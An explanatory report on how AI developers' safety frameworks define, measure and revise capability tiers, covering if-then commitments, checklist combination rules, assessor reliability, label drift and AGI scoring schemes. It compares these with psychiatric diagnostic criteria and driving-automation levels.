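# Capability tiers in AI safety frameworks: how they are defined, measured and changed

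## What a capability tier is and what it has to do

A capability tier is a level of AI ability to which a developer attaches protections. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) assess each new model against these tiers, usually before release. They use the results to decide how heavily to guard the model against theft, what to let users do with it and, at the highest tiers, under what conditions they may continue developing it. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking tiers to protections. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers, chiefly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

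OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, placed the model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating led to stronger safeguards. If another competent team had applied the same definition to the same model and arrived at High, the protections would depend on who did the assessment. A tier therefore has to pick out the models that need protection, and pick out the same ones whoever applies it.

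### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If Y is not ready, the developer delays release or development until it is.

His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, so the safeguards must withstand jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules). The developer must also keep the model's weights,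 the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

The promise is conditional partly to save money, since models without the ability don't need the expensive protections. A conditional promise also lets people who disagree about timing sign the same document, because someone who expects the dangerous ability next year expects protections next year, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond testing. A company that forecasts its own progress can also work out the deadline for each protection. All of this assumes that the developer can tell when X has happened.

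### From the first policy to the first laws

Anthropic was the first company to publish a document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and four more joined later. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve published policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them had capability thresholds.

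Legislators then adopted the idea. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois, the third state listed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners. In the European Union, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. Developers also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

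### Ability, protection and tolerable harm

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes its AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards as sets of technical and operational protections, although people speak of "an ASL-3 model" as though the phrase named an ability. The policy uses a separate name, CBRN-3, for the ability that called for the third level. A model with that ability can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

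A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards or a new decision. A safeguard standard is the set of protections required at a capability threshold against misuse, theft of the model or harmful behaviour by the model. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

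In principle a risk threshold tells a developer where to put the capability threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Take invented figures: 200 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $50 million of damage per success give $100 million a year. If a model lifts the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $300 million, of which the model has added $200 million. A developer that tolerates no more than $200 million of added harm would put its capability threshold at whatever ability produces that 3%.

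However, nobody knows N, P and h well enough to calculate risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Capability thus serves as a proxy for risk, but equally capable models can pose different risks. A model may pose little risk behind strong safeguards and a great deal if its weights are on the open internet. The amount of computation used in training is a cruder proxy. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study.

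### Checklists and the rules that combine them

Many capability thresholds depend on several features at once. A feature checklist defines a tier by a set of features and a combination rule for how many of them, or which ones, a model must have. There are four common combination rules.

| Combination rule | A model reaches the tier when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | it has every feature | It can guide a novice through both the production and the release of a weapon |
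| Any | it has one feature or more | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or it can carry out the whole synthesis of a threat without human help |
| At least k | it has k or more of the n features | It passes three or more of five tests |
| Weighted sum | the points for its features reach a cut-off | Writing an exploit earns 3 points, finding a flaw 2, drafting a phishing email 1; the cut-off is 4 |

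The example for "any" condenses OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR reprints. The other examples are illustrations. Mathematically, three of the four rules are special cases of the weighted sum. "At least k" is a weighted sum in which every feature earns one point, "all" is "at least k" with k equal to n, and "any" is "at least k" with k equal to 1.

The choice of rule also determines which mistakes are more likely, with "any" erring towards protection and "all" towards release. Suppose a checklist has five features, and an assessor wrongly ticks an absent feature one time in twenty, independently each time. A model with none of the features will still reach the tier in about 23% of assessments under "any" (1 − 0.95^5), but in only about 0.1% under "at least three". If the assessor misses a present feature equally often, the "all" rule will fail to place a model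 with all five features in the tier about 23% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since one badly run test session can affect every item.

A threshold written in ordinary prose often contains several conditions. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry has at least four, all of which must hold: the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", the assistance goes beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, the person receiving it has only a basic relevant background, and it enables that person to create a known threat. OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful", so two assessors who agree on the wording can still disagree about how much help is enough.

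### Reliability, validity and evidence

Reliability is whether repeated or independent assessments of the same model give the same tier. Validity is whether the tier reflects the danger or ability it is meant to measure. A rule that put every model above some amount of training computation in the top tier would be very reliable but a poor guide to danger.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the frameworks themselves, illustrates the difference. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and had a language model judge whether the company had announced each change. Three separate runs agreed with one another at 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed with Zhu's own reviewed judgements at only 0.69 to 0.71, because all three used the category "partially announced" far more freely. Zhu then re-examined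 the disputed cases and changed many of the original codes, which raised the runs' agreement with Zhu to about 0.85. The runs' agreement with one another could not by itself show whether they or Zhu had applied the category correctly.

Assessments of AI models can also disagree because of differences in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt, further training, more tools or a larger computing budget. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), with no sign of a plateau. Two careful teams with different budgets could therefore place the same model on different sides of a tier's threshold. Tests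 can also overestimate a model's ability, for example when it does well only because it saw similar problems in training.

Rule-out evidence shows that a model is below a threshold, rule-in evidence shows that it has crossed one, and the two usually come from different tests. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they commonly set tasks that are strictly easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on the easier task after serious elicitation very probably cannot do the dangerous one, but doing well shows only that it can do the easier task.

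As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the developer loses its rule-out evidence without gaining any rule-in evidence. Anthropic (2026) reported being in this position when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. It had also found pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

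A developer in that position can make a precautionary designation, which means treating a model as above a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is below. Several did something close to this in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they announced either that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer for similar reasons, with protections that start when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near. Both policies seem sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a label was assigned as a precaution or rests on proof.

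### Five ways a label can drift

Label drift happens when a tier keeps its name but something behind the name changes. There are five kinds, and drift can make a tier stricter or looser.

1. The definition changes. Google DeepMind once set its threshold for automated AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. In the next version, as Zhu found, the wording was "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its levels.
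2. The tests change or become too easy. The best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anterola and colleagues exclude it from their measures of risk because it no longer separates one strong model from another.
3. The baseline for comparison moves. Many thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. OpenAI fixes the alternative at the tools of 2021. If a company instead compared each model with whatever was available on the day, that would include last year's models. Imagine four yearly models, each of which adds ten percentage points to a novice's chance of success. Against the newest alternative the uplift is ten points every year, and against a fixed one it reaches forty.
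4. The standard of evidence changes. OpenAI at first said that Astra might reach the Critical level, and after more tests that it did. A company that assigns a label at "might" for one model and waits for "does" with the next has changed what the label means without editing a word of the definition.
5. The consequences change. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The definition of High can stay exactly as it was and bring less protection.

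A single edit can do more than one of these. Google DeepMind changed a definition by dropping the "2x" and loosened a baseline by dropping the years 2020 to 2024.

Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Where a company had explained a revision in a changelog or an announcement, someone reading only that explanation could not have identified 64% of the material changes and their direction. The figure is 30% on a looser count that accepts an explanation if it names the general class of commitment.

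The finding about direction is more robust, because the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% whichever company one leaves out. The 64% depends on where one draws the line between a full and a partial announcement. The coders disagreed about that line, and all of them except Zhu were language models. The figure also excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a complete mark-up of the text. Only 69 of the changes concerned triggers and thresholds, and among those Zhu repeatedly found that a number had been removed while the adjective remained, as happened with Google DeepMind's "2x".

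## Tiers for general intelligence: levels, domains and scores

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. Several groups have tried to break that idea into tiers or scores. These schemes don't decide which safeguards a model gets, but their designers, like people who set capability thresholds, have to choose what to count and how to combine many results into one verdict.

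### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on two scales. The Google DeepMind team reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether it has been deployed. They count learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help towards AGI, but not physical tasks.

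One scale is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well, and it has only two values, narrow and general. Above Level 0 (no AI), the performance levels are:

| Level | Performance | Narrow system placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
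| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The tasks are cognitive, and the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a model's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level as a general system, a model must perform at that level on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed them as Emerging AGI and placed no general system higher.

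This is an "at least k" rule that specifies neither k nor the list of tasks. The paper proposes no benchmark, because its authors thought the job too complex and wanted many disciplines and organisations to take part. They expected the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. In the same passage, they say that a system reaches a level if it passes the majority of a future benchmark, and that a sceptic can show it has not reached the level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A model that passed 70 tasks out of 100 would reach the level by majority, probably miss it under "a very high percentage", and certainly miss it if failing a few tasks that people can typically do were enough to disqualify it.

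A 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso". This is harmless compared with label drift, because readers can see that the name has changed. A less visible change came in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind scheme that shares three authors with the earlier paper. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system gets a percentile for each faculty and no overall level. The percentiles now refer to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, including people who lack the skill. For example, a model that translates Portuguese like a weak student would fall well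 below the median of people who know Portuguese, but far above the median of all adults who finished school in a country where few of them speak it.

Burnell and colleagues specify who should judge more exactly than the 2023 paper does. They want private test questions, outside auditors for both the tasks and the results, and human volunteers who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They also come close to an "all" rule, holding that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Their published profiles describe hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet complete a profile for a real system.

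### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real models in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that most modern intelligence tests follow. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the theory also covers physical and sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and movement, which the AGI definition leaves out.

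That leaves ten domains worth ten points each, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, understanding what other people believe two, and planning and adaptation one each.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
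| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 in only one, long-term memory storage. This is the ability to keep new information, such as what a user discussed with the model the day before.

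People grade the models by hand, using task descriptions and sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues instead of a fixed test, so they can switch to better tests as these appear. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from differences between graders.

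A model's total is a weighted sum of its domain scores, and a model is an AGI at 100%. Reaching 100% takes full marks in every domain, so at that cut-off the weighted sum is the same as an "all" rule, and strength in mathematics can't make up for a missing memory. Strengths offset weaknesses only in scores below 100%, which are the scores that people quote. The paper warns that a model could total 90% with a zero in memory storage and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the whole profile next to the total.

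Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the average itself is wrong, because a general intelligence should have no crippling weakness. He replaces it with a family of averages,

M_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p),

where s_i is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains and p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the n scores and take the nth root), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it becomes the lowest single score. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table. The geometric mean gives 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. His own measure, which averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, gives 24%, against 7% for GPT-4.

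The objection is sound, but Fourati's figures depend heavily on how he handles a score of zero. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with one in a million. Replacing it with 1% would give a mean of about 39% instead of 16%. He points out that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different scales to match.

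*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) calls the scheme a "flat checklist" and argues that equal weights give too high a score to a model with no lasting memory. It offers illustrative weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, and so on down to 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. Applied to the scores in the table, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to 64%. The score rises, contrary to what the criticism would suggest, because memory storage counts for less than it does under equal weights.

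The number of domains also affects how much each one counts. Reynolds points out that the underlying theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally gives GPT-5 a score of 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from the same theory and gives half the total to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50%.

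Reynolds's other objection is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores from a single test session. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today but 30% on similar problems in a fresh session tomorrow, the first score is a poor guide to what the model can reliably do. Reynolds would retest after a delay, without aids such as stored context, and report how much of the profile persists. That would take more work than testing once, but it addresses an error that changing the domain weights cannot fix.

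### Two profiles with the same average

Two models with the same average score can reach different tiers, depending on how the tiers are defined. For example, suppose an invented model A scores 6 out of 10 in all ten domains, while an invented model B scores 10 in six domains and 0 in the other four. Both average 60% if the domains are weighted equally. Only A reaches a tier that requires at least 5 in every domain, and only B reaches one that requires at least 9 in six domains. A averages 60% under any weights, but under Reynolds's weights B could average anything from 48% to 72%, depending on which six domains it is good at.

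*A Definition of AGI* would report the same total for both models. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) would favour A. It proposes a ladder of levels with a pass mark for each family of tests. A system must reach the pass mark in every family, judged by its worst result in each, so B would fail.

That seems right for judging generality, but it could be badly wrong for judging danger, because B may be the model that needs safeguards. If its six strong domains include knowledge, reasoning and reading, it could advise someone on building a weapon even though it can't follow a tune. Morris and colleagues make the related point that a system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and say that such systems could come before it or after it. So a developer can't tell from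 an AGI score, even a well-computed one, whether a model needs safeguards.

### OpenAI's ladder

OpenAI's scheme has no domains or percentiles. The company showed its staff a five-level scale on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels:

1. Chatbots, which can converse.
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving.
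3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

The news site ForkLog reported that a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an Agent can act for a user over several days. OpenAI rated itself at Level 1, close to Level 2. ForkLog, citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI might adjust the levels over time.

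Each rung has a single item, but the scheme still needs a rule for combining rungs, because the short definitions don't say whether a system must meet every lower rung before it counts as reaching a higher one. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, which sounds like an Innovator. The company was also puzzled by the model's low scores on a set of unfamiliar games that ordinary people can solve, which sounds like something short of a Reasoner. The model could be at Level 1 if the rungs are cumulative, but it is at Level 4 if only the highest rung counts.

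It was also unclear what the scale measured. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI acts largely on its own and does better than people at most work that has economic value, but none of the five levels is called AGI. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly said the scale was for human-level AI. The objection has some merit, since no single person can do the work of a whole organisation.

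### One model, two scores on the same day

Whether a model counts as AGI thus depends heavily on which scheme one picks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so this is a demonstration, and other people applying his method might reach different verdicts.

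In September 2026 a single test produced a similar split. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the day the model launched.

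The difference comes from the harness, the software that determines which tools a model can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". On the Standard harness, it needed maximum effort to reach 62.7%, and that run cost about $26,000, compared with about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%.

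OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented a score of 99.9% as the top of the scale and quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra had in effect reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era because of that score. ARC Prize did not endorse that claim, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize did credit Astra with a major advance and reported that, on the Provider Adapter harness, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But it had warned when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra did not.

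ARC Prize has the stronger argument, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and one family of games can't establish that. Still, both of Astra's scores are valid for different purposes. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, is the right one for comparing models. TNW had repeated a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The other harness is more informative about what people can get the model to do, because any developer can switch on the same features. A different harness can also raise other models' scores. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

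In March, Burnell and colleagues had argued for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that the result is awkward, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This matters less for a safety threshold, because a malicious user will use the tools too. But a developer that set a tier at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness, because Astra scored above 80% with one harness and below it with another on the same day.

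## Older graded scales: psychiatric diagnosis, driving automation and laboratory containment

Astra got two scores because ARC Prize ran one test in two ways. Similarly, two clinicians who interview the same patient may reach different diagnoses, and psychiatrists have spent decades measuring how often this happens. Vehicle engineers and microbiologists also have graded scales but deal with this problem in other ways.

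### Five of nine symptoms

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines disorders by checklists. In the fifth edition, DSM-5, the main criterion for major depression is at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. This is an "at least k" rule with one extra condition. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 227 include low mood or loss of interest and so meet the criterion. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* points out that two people with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common.

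The rule for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has more parts. After a traumatic event, a person must have at least one of five intrusive symptoms (such as flashbacks), one of two kinds of avoidance, two of seven changes in thinking and mood, and two of six signs of heightened arousal. The number of qualifying combinations is

31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120,

where each factor is the number of ways to satisfy one part. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013), in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, found 79,794 combinations under the previous edition, so the revision multiplied the number by eight. They argue that such a broad label is a poor way to classify people for research.

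The count weights rare and common combinations equally, although some symptoms tend to occur together. It also can't show whether clinicians agree on who has the disorder.

### Two clinicians, one patient

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested whether clinicians agreed on diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes how 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients at 11 hospitals and clinics. More than 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later. The gap was long enough for the two diagnoses to be independent and short enough that few patients would recover or fall ill in between. The clinicians didn't know of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

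Two clinicians who merely guess will still agree on some patients. The trials therefore reported kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures in *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* make a convenient example. Of 87 people who took a structured interview twice, 55 met the criteria for PTSD both times, 21 neither time and 11 only once. That is 87% agreement, but since most of these people had PTSD, chance alone would produce about 58%. Kappa is (0.874 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.70.

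*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) measured agreement between clinicians using kappa, which corrects for chance. It reported a kappa of 0.67 for PTSD and only 0.28 for major depression. At the Houston site, which tested both, the kappas were 0.69 and 0.25. Given how often clinicians there made each diagnosis, these kappas imply that when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other did too about 82% of the time, compared with about 52% for depression.

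Clinicians agreed much more often on the disorder with 636,120 combinations than on the one with 227. The number of ways to qualify for a diagnosis is evidently a poor guide to its reliability. Regier and colleagues think the main reason is that many patients qualify for several disorders at once. If one clinician records PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, and another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms, they agree only on PTSD.

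Agreement also varied widely between sites that used the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Reliability therefore depends on the assessors and the cases as well as the wording. A company that publishes a clear definition has not shown that others can apply it consistently.

Psychiatrists disagreed about how much agreement between clinicians is enough. The DSM-5 trials classed kappas of 0.40 to 0.59 as "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". A letter written before the results came out, *Standards for DSM-5 reliability*, objected that a study of children's skin lesions had called its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Regier and colleagues had expected lower figures than in the DSM-IV trials, which used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and often had two clinicians rate a video of the same interview.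 "Good" is a generous word for 0.40, as the letter argued, but the newer design better reflects ordinary practice. Rating the same video is like having two people score the same set of AI test results. Their agreement would reveal little about whether a second team, running its own tests, would put the model in the same tier.

A reliable checklist may still not be valid. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* compared people's symptoms with the criteria for ten disorders. Of those with five or more symptoms, 58.7% didn't meet the criteria for any of the ten because their symptoms didn't fall into the required combinations, though some of them may not have needed treatment. An AI model could likewise have several worrying abilities without meeting any company's definition of a dangerous model.

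A field trial of AI tiers would have too few cases. Clarke and colleagues calculated that, for a disorder affecting 5% of patients, estimating kappa with reasonable precision requires 560 patients, 28 of them with the disorder. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few of those models are near any given threshold.

### Six features and two assessors

A calculation can partly make up for the missing data. Suppose two assessors separately judge the same model against a tier with six features, and each assessor judges each feature correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

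| Rule | Features the model really has | Chance that one assessor places it in the tier | Chance that two assessors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 53% | 50% |
| All six | 5 | 6% | 89% |
| At least five | 6 | 89% | 80% |
| At least five | 5 | 62% | 53% |
| Any | 0 | 47% | 50% |

The first row is 0.9^6 = 0.53 for one assessor, and 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50 for agreement between two. Assessors who are right nine times out of ten on every feature therefore agree on the tier only about half the time. To agree 90% of the time under the "all six" rule, they would need to be right on each feature more than 99% of the time.

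Allowing one miss raises agreement on a model with all six features from 50% to 80%. But it also lowers the threshold, so agreement on a model with exactly five features drops from 89% to 53%. Any rule has hard cases near its threshold, so a developer that switches from "all six" to "at least five" changes which models are hard to classify. This may be sensible if the models that become hard to classify are rarer or if mistakes about them matter less.

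In practice, an assessor's errors often occur together, as with the clinician who attributes every symptom to PTSD. If they always occurred together, so that 90% of assessors got all six features right and 10% got all six wrong, two assessors would agree 82% of the time under either rule for a model with all six features. The figure for AI assessments probably lies between the extremes.

### Who is driving

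Engineers who grade driving automation avoid most of this trouble because their levels don't depend on test results. Their scale comes from SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, assigns each feature a level according to how it divides the driving between a person and the machine.

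| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when the system can't cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person | not applicable |
| 1 | shared | person | person | limited conditions |
| 2 | system | person | person | limited conditions |
| 3 | system | system | person, when asked | limited conditions |
| 4 | system | system | system | limited conditions |
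| 5 | system | system | system | wherever a typical driver could go |

Each step up gives the system another part of the driving or, at Level 5, removes the limit on where it can work. The scale leaves no doubt about whether a feature has to meet the lower levels first, unlike OpenAI's five-level ladder. The levels apply to individual features, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 automated parking.

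The manufacturer assigns a driving automation feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, so anyone with the design documents should arrive at the same level. The level doesn't indicate how well or how safely the car drives. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. A Level 5 feature remains at Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle, and a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the one who is supposed to take over.

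Assigning tiers by design intent can't work for dangerous abilities in AI. Companies don't design chatbots to help with biological weapons, so nearly every model would be in the lowest tier. After training a general-purpose model, a developer has to find out what it can do.

### Revisions and "Level 2+"

SAE International first published its driving automation scale in January 2014. It took most of the scale from a German scheme and added Level 5. It revised the scale in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2016 edition kept the original names, numbers and distinctions between levels. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, later editions included more about the people involved, including those who assist vehicles remotely.

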